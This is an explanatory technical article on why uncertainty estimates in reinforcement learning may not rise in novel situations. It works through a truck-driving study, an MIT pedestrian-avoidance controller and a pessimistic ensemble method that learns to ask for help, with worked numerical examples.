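# Why uncertainty estimates may not rise in novel scenarios, and what this means for safety-critical reinforcement learning

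## What an uncertainty estimate in reinforcement learning measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation, and this rule is now usually a neural network. The network produces an action for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training, which is a problem when it is used near people. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the network's uncertainty alongside each action, so that a car or robot can slow down, stop or call for help when the estimate rises. In several experiments, however, the estimate hardly changed in unfamiliar situations.

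### A truck on a highway

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, simulated a 16-metre truck and trailer on a one-way, three-lane highway among 25 cars. The state $s$ lists the positions and speeds of the truck and the vehicles within 200 metres of it. Once per simulated second, the policy picks one of ten actions $a$. Nine of them combine speeding up, holding speed or slowing down with staying in lane or moving left or right, and the tenth is hard braking. The simulator then moves the traffic on, and the agent receives a reward that grows with the truck's speed. A collision, a drive off the road or a near miss subtracts 10 points from the reward, and starting a lane change subtracts 1.

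A good driver gives up a little speed now to avoid a crash later, so the agent has to maximise the sum of future rewards, called the return:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At the value Hoel and his co-authors used, 0.99, a reward 100 seconds away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. The action value is the return to expect, on average, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

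$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi]$$

A neural network learns to approximate this function, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. If the network assigns 40 to "change left" and 37 to "stay in lane", the truck changes lanes. These values don't indicate whether training included many similar scenes or none. Hoel and colleagues describe an agent that trained on one-way traffic and would keep issuing decisions "without any warning" if it met oncoming cars.

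### Chance and ignorance

The outcome of a lane change can be hard to predict for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, while epistemic uncertainty, also called model uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge. More data would reduce only the epistemic kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word and not the result of the toss. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, give examples from traffic. The uncertainty is aleatoric at an intersection with a blocked view, where a car may or may not emerge, and epistemic when an agent trained only on normal driving meets a speeding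 driver.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the agent measures. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model of how far cars travel in a fixed time. If nobody records speed, the variation in distance looks random, however many cars are observed. Once speed is in the data, it explains the variation, and if every car so far drove at the same speed, the remaining uncertainty about other speeds is epistemic. Uncertainty from a hazard that the sensors don't measure is therefore aleatoric, and more data from the same sensors will not remove it.

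The number a method reports can also differ from the uncertainty the model ought to have. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) equates the reducible part of a prediction's uncertainty with the amount by which that uncertainty would fall if the learner received unlimited new data. This amount is $H[p_n] - H[p_\infty]$, where $p_n$ is the prediction after $n$ training examples and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Nobody has unlimited data, so practical methods compute an approximation from the network at hand, and the paper warns that the most widely used approximation can be highly inaccurate.

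### Where the number comes from

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. It switches off a random selection of a network's units on each training pass and is normally disabled once training ends. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) kept it on to estimate uncertainty. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, so the outputs differ slightly. The average output is the prediction, and the variance of the outputs, plus a constant for noise in the data, is the uncertainty estimate. Gal and Ghahramani derived the procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over possible networks instead of a single network. Any network that already uses dropout can produce this estimate without retraining, but nothing in the procedure forces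 the variance to shrink as data accumulate.

An ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture and different histories. Each starts from its own random weights, and in the "bootstrapped" version each also trains on its own random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), promoted ensembles as a simple non-Bayesian source of uncertainty estimates. On inputs that were common in training, all members had to fit much the same targets, so they agree. Elsewhere training constrains the outputs far less, and the accidents of starting weights and samples show up as disagreement. For an agent with $K$ members, where member $k$ predicts the value $\mu_k$ and the average is $\mu$, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty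 in Reinforcement Learning*, write the epistemic estimate as

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k - \mu)^2$$

and they use the same formula for dropout, with passes in place of members. The obvious worry is that the members may all extrapolate in the same way and so agree where none of them had data; some designs add a fixed, untrained network to each member, a random prior function, to keep them apart.

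The third method learns the whole distribution of returns. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to output, for each action, the probabilities of 51 evenly spaced returns between −10 and 10. Each training step shrinks the predicted distribution for the next state by the discount factor, shifts it by the reward just received, and moves the current prediction towards the result. The mean of the distribution is the usual $Q(s,a)$. An action that always returns 5 has the same mean as one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, but the second is riskier. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, the method matters in robotics because it captures such differences in risk.

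The spread of this distribution estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues stress that it describes randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. The spread can also be an inaccurate measure of that randomness. Their Atari games were deterministic, yet the learned distributions were often broad and close to bell-shaped, which they attribute to the way their method discretises the effect of discounting. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an epistemic counterpart, which samples plausible models of the environment and averages over the randomness within each one to get a single value per model. The spread of those values reflects uncertainty about which model is right.

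### Five predictions by hand

Suppose five networks each predict the probability that a manoeuvre will end in a collision.

| Manoeuvre | Five predictions | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.0227 |

For A, the distances from the mean are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Their squares add up to 0.001, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.0002. For B, the squares add up to 0.1134, and 0.09 of that comes from the last network, which is 0.30 above the mean. Both manoeuvres have a predicted risk of 10 per cent, but the variance for B is more than a hundred times larger. If all five networks had predicted 0.50, the variance would be zero. A weather forecaster can similarly be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, an example Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow to distinguish a probability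 from confidence in it.

Using variance to measure epistemic uncertainty equates it with disagreement between models, and not everyone accepts this. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the definitions, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one giving an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by disagreement, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain plausible.

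An ensemble that wrongly predicts safety can show almost no disagreement simply because its predicted probabilities of collision are all near zero. A network that predicts a probability first computes an unbounded score and then converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of −5, −6, −8, −10 and −11 differ widely, with a variance of 5.2, but every resulting probability is below 0.7 per cent and the variance of the probabilities is under 0.00001. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) measures the spread of the scores.

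### From the number to the brakes

One way to let the estimate influence behaviour is to make uncertain actions more expensive. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, built a robot controller that compares 11 short motions with different headings and executes the one with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost} = \lambda_v \operatorname{Var}(P_{\text{coll}}) + \lambda_c \operatorname{E}(P_{\text{coll}}) + \lambda_g\, t_{\text{goal}}$$

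Here $P_{\text{coll}}$ is the predicted collision probability, $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal, and the first term is the variance penalty. The final weights were 200 for variance, 25 for the mean and 2 for time. Leaving time aside, the terms for manoeuvre A from the table add up to 0.04 + 2.5 = 2.54, and those for manoeuvre B add up to 4.54 + 2.5 = 7.04. With time in seconds, the controller would take a detour of up to 2.25 seconds to avoid B, although the predicted risk is identical. Kahn and colleagues had earlier multiplied an uncertainty-adjusted collision probability by the square of the speed, so that their robots slowed down when uncertainty was high. Lütjens and colleagues dropped the speed factor because slowing down is not always safe, for instance on a highway.

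The penalty affects the robot's choice only through differences in variance between the available motions. If the variance rises by the same amount for all of them, their ranking does not change, and the robot behaves as before.

A threshold responds to the level itself. In the highway study, Hoel and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the ensemble's action values by their mean and ruled out every action for which this ratio exceeded a limit. If no action survived, a fallback took over: stay in lane and brake at 4 m/s². Their later work with ensembles hands control to a complete backup policy. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest value on average across the members, and $u(s,a^*)$ the variance of the members' values for it, as in the ensemble formula above. With a threshold $\sigma_e^2$, the rule is

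$$u(s,a^*) < \sigma_e^2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{take } a^*, \qquad u(s,a^*) \ge \sigma_e^2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{follow the backup policy}$$

In the highway study, researchers chose the limit by observing the ratio during test episodes that resembled training. Sedlmeier and colleagues propose the average uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. If those values followed a bell curve, about one familiar situation in six would exceed this limit. A lower limit causes more needless interventions, which can worsen performance. In *Centaur* (2025), a study of automated driving, fallback layers notably reduced the driving score whichever uncertainty measure triggered them. A higher limit risks missed detections, which are novel situations that matter but in which the estimate stays below the limit. Both ways of choosing the limit use only familiar data, so neither can establish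 how far the estimate will rise on unfamiliar data.

### What counts as novel

"Novel" has at least three senses in this literature, and the highway truck example can illustrate the differences. The truck's network receives only positions, speeds and lane changes.

A driving situation can be novel to the designer, in its input to the network, or in the action it requires. A driverless delivery pod moving at 20 m/s may be a vehicle the designer never thought of, but the network receives the same kind of input as for any slow car, and overtaking is still the right action. Designers know about speeding, but a car far ahead pulling away at 60 m/s is improbable under the training distribution (out-of-distribution, or OOD), because the cars in training had desired speeds between 15 and 35 m/s. The right action is still to carry on. With black ice under ordinary traffic, the designer knows about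 ice and the input matches thousands of training examples, but the truck needs to brake much earlier.

The ice matters most for safety, but any estimator that uses only the current input must give the same estimate on ice as on dry asphalt when the inputs are identical. The estimate may well rise for the speeding car, where a rise serves no purpose. As for the pod, Lütjens and colleagues observe that behaviour humans consider novel need not be novel to a model that generalises well. Charpentier and colleagues require epistemic uncertainty to be greater in environments very different from training, and they also require an agent to assign higher uncertainty where it does not generalise. The speeding car and the ice show that a method can meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

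### The assumption under test

The case for using uncertainty as a novelty alarm rests on a claim about data. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state that epistemic uncertainty "tends to be higher in areas of low data density". They rely on a conjecture by Christopher Bishop from 1994 and on a 1996 doctoral thesis by Cazhaow Qazaz, which showed for certain regression models and multi-layer neural networks that epistemic uncertainty at an input $x$ is roughly inversely proportional to the density $p(x)$ of the training inputs there:

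$$\sigma_{\text{epis}}(x) \propto p^{-1}(x)$$

Halve the density of training examples, and the uncertainty should roughly double. The 2020 paper hardens the tendency into an inequality. With $\mathbb{I}$ for the state–action pairs that occurred in training, $\mathbb{O}$ for those that did not, and $U_Q$ for the epistemic uncertainty of the learned action values, Sedlmeier and colleagues write

$$U_Q(\mathbb{O}) > U_Q(\mathbb{I})$$

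on condition that the estimation method is suitable. A great deal hangs on that condition. The inequality also treats every pair outside the training set alike, whether it lies a hair's breadth from a training example or nowhere near one, and a network that generalises well ought to be confident about the near ones.

Bickford Smith and colleagues object to the general claim that epistemic uncertainty increases for "out-of-data examples", which they quote from an influential 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal. They list it among the misleading implications of the way the field talks about uncertainty. In 2019, Sedlmeier and colleagues called it an open question whether dropout and bootstrap methods are suitable for detecting OOD inputs in deep reinforcement learning, and set out to measure this.

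## The pedestrian-avoidance experiment in which uncertainty did not rise

A year before that study, Lütjens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had found a case in which dropout and bootstrapping together failed to detect a change. They built their robot controller with campus shuttle buses and small rovers in mind. A policy trained only with pedestrians who step aside may rely on that behaviour, so they wanted a controller whose uncertainty would rise when people behaved differently. Their abstract describes the result as a policy that "knows what it does not know".

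The experiment tested the controller in five unfamiliar scenarios. Uncertainty rose in the four that tampered with the robot's observations. It did not rise noticeably in the fifth, where the pedestrians behaved differently, although that situation had motivated the work.

### How the controller predicts a collision

The simulation contains one robot and one pedestrian. At every time step, the robot's networks receive the pedestrian's position, velocity and radius, the relative position of the robot's goal, and the observations and actions from the preceding steps. They do not receive the pedestrian's destination. Each network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. Lütjens and colleagues chose LSTMs because a person's recent path gives clues about where that person is going. Each network has only one layer of 16 units,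 and training took 20 minutes on a rented server with two virtual processors.

Five networks, trained on different samples, predict the probability of a collision for each of the robot's 11 candidate straight-line movements. Each network makes twenty predictions per movement, with dropout randomly switching off about 30 per cent of its units each time. This yields 100 predictions per movement. The whole calculation takes about 32 milliseconds per step. The controller then picks the movement with the lowest weighted sum of prediction variance (weight 200), mean collision probability (25) and time to goal (2). It carries out that movement for one time step, then repeats the process with new observations.

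The networks learn from a data set in which everything the robot observed and did during an episode is labeled 1 if it hit the pedestrian and 0 if it did not. The pedestrian reacts to the robot during the episode, so the label depends partly on that reaction. A close pass may get the label 0 only because the pedestrian moved out of the way, and the networks then learn that such passes are safe.

Lütjens and colleagues raised the weight on variance linearly during training, from −50,000 to 200. A negative weight favours uncertain movements, so early in training the robot tried movements for which its networks' predictions differed. A robot that avoids uncertain movements from the start may never find a good route. When they kept the weight constant and placed an obstacle close to the starting point, 80 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The early exploration probably also gave the networks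 a fairly wide range of encounters to learn from, which matters for interpreting the test with uncooperative pedestrians.

### Four kinds of faulty observation

In a simple first demonstration, Lütjens and colleagues trained a small network only on obstacles to the robot's right and then placed one on its left. For headings that led straight into the obstacle, the network predicted a collision in some cases and a safe passage in others. But the variance was high for those headings, so a controller with a variance penalty would steer elsewhere.

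For the main tests, they trained the controller with a pedestrian who followed the reciprocal velocity obstacles (RVO) rule, under which both parties share responsibility for avoiding each other. They then corrupted the robot's observations in four ways that had not occurred in training. In one test they added random noise to the pedestrian's position and velocity, with standard deviations of 0.5 metres and 0.5 metres per second. In another they dropped each observation with a probability of 20 per cent. In the other two they hid either the velocity or the position completely, as a failed sensor might.

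| Observations | Summed variance | Relative to training | Average per movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 1.0 | 0.033 |
| Noise added | 0.820 | 2.3 | 0.075 |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 3.8 | 0.125 |
| Some observations dropped | 1.93 | 5.3 | 0.175 |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 6.6 | 0.219 |

The summed variance adds up the variances for all 11 movements at one time step. Lütjens and colleagues averaged it over 20 randomly initialised sessions, 50 episodes and every time step. The last column is this average divided by 11, which gives the mean variance per movement. A set of probabilities can have a variance of at most 0.25, which occurs only when half of them are 0 and half are 1. The 0.219 for hidden positions is close to this maximum, so without the pedestrian's position, the hundred predictions for a typical movement must have split fairly evenly between "collision"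 and "no collision".

These increases are large, but they are averages, and an alarm has to work at individual time steps. The paper gives standard deviations of 0.033 for familiar observations and between 0.064 and 0.134 for corrupted ones, but does not specify whether they describe variation between sessions, episodes or time steps. If they describe variation between sessions, the values for familiar and corrupted observations could overlap much more at single time steps than they appear to in the table.

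Lütjens and colleagues also compared their controller's collisions with those of a baseline that had the same networks and training but a variance weight of zero. The two did about equally well on familiar observations. With noise, hidden positions or hidden velocities, the controller that penalized variance had fewer collisions. In one illustrated run with noise, the baseline hit the pedestrian after five time steps, while the other controller steered around the pedestrian. With dropped observations, the two again had similar numbers of collisions, though the baseline took longer to reach its goal.

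The size of the rise in variance therefore does not match how much the penalty helped. Dropped observations caused the second-largest rise, but the penalty did not clearly reduce collisions in that case, whereas noise caused the smallest rise and the penalty did help. Lütjens and colleagues interpret the relative size of the rise as a measure of how novel the observations are to the model. That may be right, but it does not measure how much danger the novelty brings.

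### Pedestrians who do not step aside

Lütjens and colleagues describe the test with uncooperative pedestrians in one paragraph of their paper's discussion. They trained the controller with cooperative RVO pedestrians, tested it with uncooperative ones, and found that the uncertainty values "did not significantly increase". They don't report the variance, the collision rate, or how much room the robot left in this test, and they don't say whether "significantly" refers to a statistical test.

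They also don't define how an uncooperative pedestrian walks. The documentation of gym-collision-avoidance, a simulator from the same MIT group, lists a non-cooperative policy that moves at "constant velocity toward goal position", and they probably used something similar. Such a pedestrian walks straight ahead whatever the robot does.

Other parts of the paper are more optimistic. The abstract claims that the policy cautiously avoids pedestrians who show unseen behaviour. The opening illustration shows an uncooperative pedestrian on a personal vehicle, and its caption says the controller detects the novelty and keeps clear. Lütjens and colleagues opened the workshop version instead with an obstacle on the side where training had never placed one. All the published measurements of rising uncertainty and safer behaviour come from the demonstration with the obstacle on the left and the four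 tests with corrupted observations. The only reported result for a change in pedestrian behaviour is that uncertainty stayed roughly the same.

### Perhaps the pedestrians were not new to the network

Lütjens and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the uncertainty estimate did not rise. One is that uncooperative pedestrians may not have been novel to the model, because RVO pedestrians also walk in a straight line when they are far from the robot.

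The rule that RVO pedestrians follow makes this quite plausible. *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2019) describes an RVO agent as choosing the collision-free velocity closest to its preferred velocity, which points at its goal. If nobody is nearby, the preferred velocity is collision-free, so the agent walks straight to its goal, as an uncooperative pedestrian does. The networks receive only position, velocity and radius, so the two types of pedestrian produce the same kind of input for much of an episode.

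Cooperative and uncooperative pedestrians behave differently at close range, but even there the difference may seldom be visible. A cooperative pedestrian turns only if a collision threatens. If the robot has already begun to steer away, or if their paths don't cross, the cooperative pedestrian also walks straight past. Training would then contain many examples of a nearby pedestrian who does not turn, but it would lack examples of one who keeps walking while the robot is on course to hit them, because a robot that avoids people early rarely enters that situation.

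*Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, gives some evidence that a policy can cope with the change. The robot's network had trained only on encounters in which both parties followed the same avoidance strategy. When the robot met an agent that travelled in a straight line, it avoided a collision by veering further to its left than it did with a cooperative partner. This is a single illustrated case with a different network, but it shows that a robot trained with cooperative partners can still avoid an agent that does not cooperate, and that the appropriate movement is different in that case.

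If the networks' predictions remained accurate, uncertainty should not have risen, and the designer had put the boundary between familiar and novel scenarios in the wrong place. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that human programmers often set the limits of the training domain without regard to how well the model generalises. A monitor that enforces those limits will reject good predictions.

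### Perhaps dropout was overconfident

The other reason Lütjens and colleagues suggest is that dropout underestimates uncertainty. They cite work on exploration by Osband and colleagues, in which dropout gave low uncertainty on novel observations. If this is right, the uncooperative pedestrians were new to the networks and the predictions were less trustworthy, but the hundred predictions still agreed.

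The controller's design lends this some support. The variance combines disagreement between the five networks with disagreement between dropout passes within each network, and the paper does not report the two separately. Lütjens and colleagues note that averaging over many passes reduces the diversity of the ensemble. Five networks is also a small ensemble. Kahn and colleagues, whose method they extended, used 50 networks in simulation and went down to five only on a real robot, where computing time was limited. If all five networks learned that pedestrians step aside, they will agree about a pedestrian who doesn't, and only dropout can then raise the variance. It may fail to, because the spread between dropout passes need not depend on the amount of data.

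Overconfidence could still explain the flat result, although the table of corrupted observations seems to count against it. With those observations, the same networks and dropout produced variances two to seven times the familiar level, and earlier in their paper Lütjens and colleagues rely on these results to claim that the combination "reliably detects novel scenarios". But hiding the pedestrian's position gives the networks a defective input, whereas an uncooperative pedestrian gives them an intact one, with a plausible position and velocity. An estimator could respond strongly to defective inputs and still be overconfident about intact ones.

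A third possibility, which the paper does not discuss, is that the uncertainty rose only briefly. Suppose an episode lasts 40 time steps and the pedestrian's refusal to turn is visible in two of them. If the summed variance triples in those two steps, from 0.363 to 1.089, the average over the episode rises only to 0.399, or by 10 per cent. Lütjens and colleagues averaged over all time steps for the table, and if they did the same here, the average could have hidden a short, well-timed warning.

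Lütjens, Everett and How concluded their 2018 paper by calling for estimates with stronger guarantees. Their next paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), instead assumes that the true observation lies within a set distance of the measured one. Their method computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's value over that range and chooses the action with the highest bound. This protects a robot that misjudges where a pedestrian is. It would not obviously help with an uncooperative pedestrian whose position and velocity the robot measures correctly. Their 2019 simulation included non-cooperative pedestrians from the start. Training on scenarios known to be missing is sensible, but, as they conceded in 2018, nobody can design a simulation that contains every novel scenario.

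### A small change in variance can change the route

We also can't tell from a flat uncertainty estimate what the robot did. The controller chooses by comparing possible movements, so a difference between them can decide its choice even if it is too small to show up in the summed variance. For example, the robot might be able to pass close to a pedestrian or take a slightly longer route around them. The numbers below are invented, except for the weights, which come from the paper.

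| Movement | Variance | Mean collision probability | Time to goal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass, familiar pedestrian | 0.030 | 0.040 | 5.0 s | 6.0 + 1.0 + 10.0 = 17.0 |
| Wide pass | 0.025 | 0.028 | 5.7 s | 5.0 + 0.7 + 11.4 = 17.1 |
| Close pass, unfamiliar pedestrian | 0.032 | 0.040 | 5.0 s | 6.4 + 1.0 + 10.0 = 17.4 |

With a familiar pedestrian, the close pass has a cost 0.1 lower than going around, so the robot takes it. The close pass's variance of 0.030 is about what results if four of the hundred predictions put the collision probability near 0.9 and the other 96 put it near zero. If an unfamiliar pedestrian raises that variance to 0.032 and nothing else changes, the cost of the close pass rises to 17.4 and the robot goes around.

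The summed variance over the 11 movements has meanwhile risen by 0.002, about half a per cent of the training average of 0.363. This is a sixteenth of the standard deviation that Lütjens and colleagues report for familiar observations, so no sensible threshold on the sum would detect it. In the test with uncooperative pedestrians, where the uncertainty "did not significantly increase", the robot could have stayed further from the pedestrians or passed as close as ever. We can't tell which without data on distances or collisions.

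The example depends on the two routes having nearly equal costs. If the wide pass took 7 seconds instead of 5.7, it would cost 19.7, and the variance of the close pass would have to rise by almost half, to more than 0.0435, before the robot switched to the wide pass. That is impossible with a mean collision probability of 0.04, because the variance of a set of probabilities with mean $m$ cannot exceed $m(1-m)$, which here is 0.0384. For the robot to switch, the networks would also have to predict a higher mean collision probability.

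### Whether the predictions got worse

The two explanations that Lütjens and colleagues propose imply different prediction errors. If uncooperative pedestrians were not novel to the networks in any way that mattered, the predicted collision probabilities should have been about as accurate as before. If the estimator was overconfident, the predictions should have become less accurate while the hundred passes continued to produce similar results. The paper does not report prediction error for this test, so its results can't show which explanation is correct, but anyone who repeats the experiment could measure the error.

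Guérin and colleagues argue that this is how researchers should judge monitors in general. They distinguish inputs that are out-of-distribution from inputs that are "out-of-model-scope", meaning that the model gets them wrong. In one of their examples, an image classifier is right on 93.7 per cent of the original images, and its accuracy falls to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent as they brighten the images in steps. No step clearly marks where the images leave the training distribution, but researchers can count the errors at every step. A later study of how to set alarm thresholds, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), adopts the same standard and notes that even the training data often contain examples the model gets wrong.

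Errors are harder to count for robots than for image classifiers. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) trains a policy with a guaranteed bound on its performance and reports a shift only if performance in the new environment violates the bound. In tests with a grasping robot and a drone, the method detected relevant shifts within a handful of trials and was insensitive to changes that didn't affect the task. With pedestrians, some of those trials might end in collisions, so such a check should be run in simulation or on a closed track.

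To test the MIT controller's collision predictions, researchers can return a simulator to the same moment, force the robot to carry out each of the 11 movements in turn, and record how often each one ends in a collision. Counting collisions while the robot chooses its own movements would not be enough, because it might avoid them by keeping its distance even though its networks are badly wrong about what would happen in a close pass. If the networks give a close pass a 4 per cent chance of collision, but 20 per cent of close passes with uncooperative pedestrians end in one, the prediction is too low by a factor of five.

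The Brier score is a common summary of such errors. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 for none). In this example it would rise from 0.038 to 0.186. The score also rises when outcomes become harder to predict, even if the model's probabilities are right, so the comparison of 4 with 20 per cent is clearer evidence.

Together with the uncertainty estimate, this gives four possible results. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, sort the individual predictions of a classifier in the same way, into accurate or inaccurate and certain or uncertain. Applied to a whole scenario, the table looks like this:

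| | Uncertainty stays flat | Uncertainty rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction error stays flat** | The network generalises, and no alarm is needed | False alarm: the input is unusual, but the predictions still hold |
| **Prediction error rises** | Missed detection: the predictions are wrong and nothing signals it | The alarm works as intended |

The test with uncooperative pedestrians belongs in the left-hand column, but the published results don't determine the row. The four tests with corrupted observations belong in the right-hand column. The tests with noise, hidden positions and hidden velocities probably go in the bottom row, since accounting for the variance reduced collisions in those tests. The test with dropped observations might be closer to a false alarm, because the baseline had no more collisions than the cautious controller.

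Krishnan and Tickoo condense their table into one number, the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. This number can mislead when accidents are rare, so missed detections need to be counted separately. For example, if a network has low uncertainty in all 1,000 encounters, correctly predicts the 970 safe ones and misses the 30 collisions, it scores 0.97 without flagging any of the collisions.

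If the error did rise, dropout is one possible explanation for why the uncertainty did not. Another is that an uncooperative pedestrian may produce the same observations as a cooperative one until the moment the cooperative one would have turned, so the networks would have no input that distinguishes them before then. Researchers could test the role of dropout by running the five networks again with it switched off and measuring only how much they disagree. If the disagreement rose along with the error, the dropout passes had been masking it. If it stayed flat, removing dropout would not have been enough to produce a warning.

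## How a policy can act cautiously without recognising novelty

Data on distances and collisions would have shown whether the MIT robot was careful around uncooperative pedestrians, but not why. A policy can slow down, keep its distance or ask for help in an unfamiliar situation even if its uncertainty estimate has not changed. It may have learned to avoid bad outcomes in every situation, or its network may tend towards a safe output when the input is unfamiliar.

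### An action that always pays

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Ten of its actions stand for the digits 0 to 9, and each earns 1 point if it matches the image and nothing otherwise. An eleventh action, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. The agent sees only the actions' numbers, so nothing marks the eleventh as safe. After training, it is shown images of clothing, receives no further rewards and can no longer learn. A person who had only seen digits would probably take the certain 0.25 when shown a boot.

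A policy that took the action with the highest reward predicted by a single network chose the help action on fewer than 2 per cent of the clothing images. The network's predictions for the ten digit actions are extrapolations, and only one has to exceed 0.25 for the policy to choose a digit instead of help. If each prediction independently had a 20 per cent chance of exceeding 0.25, at least one would do so for 89 per cent of images.

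### Planning for the worst sampled networks

To get a more cautious policy, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained an ensemble of 2,000 such networks, whose predictions can differ for clothing. An algorithm called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation then works out a policy for the new images. It starts with a random policy and repeats these steps for 100 rounds:

1. Draw N networks and collect their predicted rewards for every action.
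2. Calculate what the current policy would earn according to each network, and keep the k networks with the lowest totals.
3. Average the predictions of those k networks.
4. Using this average, calculate each action's regret, which is how much more it would earn than the current policy.
5. Add the positive regrets to a running total for each action, and make the probability of each action proportional to its total.

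With k = 1 and N = 20 ("1-of-20"), the policy is optimised for the worst network in each sample of 20, while with 10-of-10 it is optimised for the average of all 10 networks drawn. A made-up example shows the effect of pessimism. It has three networks, three actions and k = 1, and the current policy chooses each action a third of the time.

| Network | Predicted reward for "7" | For "9" | For help | Current policy earns |
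|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A policy based on the average picks "7". The 1-of-3 policy uses network C, under which help earns 0.10 more than the current policy and the other two actions earn 0.05 less. Only help has a positive regret, so its probability rises. Later rounds draw other networks and may raise the probability of "7" or "9" again, but whenever the policy favours one of them, a network that gives that action a low reward becomes the worst in the sample.

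The help action avoids this because all the networks predict about 0.25 for it. In the 2021 version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that if training favours small weights, the weights leading to the help output shrink towards zero and leave a constant that doesn't depend on the image. They trained the digit networks without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, so anything that favoured small weights must have been another part of the training.

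When the algorithm had to find a single policy for all the clothing images, 1-of-20 asked for help on 29 per cent of them. When the algorithm worked on one image at a time, the rate was 89 per cent. For images of letters, the rates were about 6 and 68 per cent. On familiar digits, 1-of-20 asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time. Most of the letters on which it did not ask for help looked like digits, such as o, s and z, although a passage in the 2025 appendix describes the opposite pattern.

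Both tests used the same networks and images, so the networks' disagreement about each boot was also the same. The help rate tripled because of how the algorithm ranks networks. When it ranks them on all images together, it picks the network that is worst on average, which may not be the worst for a given boot. The help rate also depends on the reward for help. It was lower when the reward was 0.1 and close to 100% when the reward was 0.5. The help rate is therefore a poor measure of how unfamiliar an image is to the networks.

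The caution still depends on disagreement, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues expect to be larger for novel images, but the algorithm never classifies an image as novel and has no threshold. This is useful when no single action is always safe. In another version of the task, a correct answer $a$ earns $a+1$ points and a wrong one loses $(a+2)/9$, so a wrong "9" loses 1.22 points and a wrong "0" only 0.22. When shown clothing, the more pessimistic policies chose lower numbers. When the researchers added a help action that was only sometimes available, these policies often used it when it was available and never otherwise.

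The same approach produced slower driving in a small grid-based simulation. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and the car lost points for hitting them. In the test, they also appeared on the road. Policies that averaged the networks' outputs almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. More pessimistic policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks also applied the penalty to obstacles on the road.

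Planning for the worst network works only if at least a few networks extrapolate correctly. If 5 per cent of networks predict a penalty, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them 64 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent do, that falls to 18 per cent, and if none do, the method gives no protection. An ensemble as small as the MIT robot's, which had five networks, could easily include none that predict the penalty.

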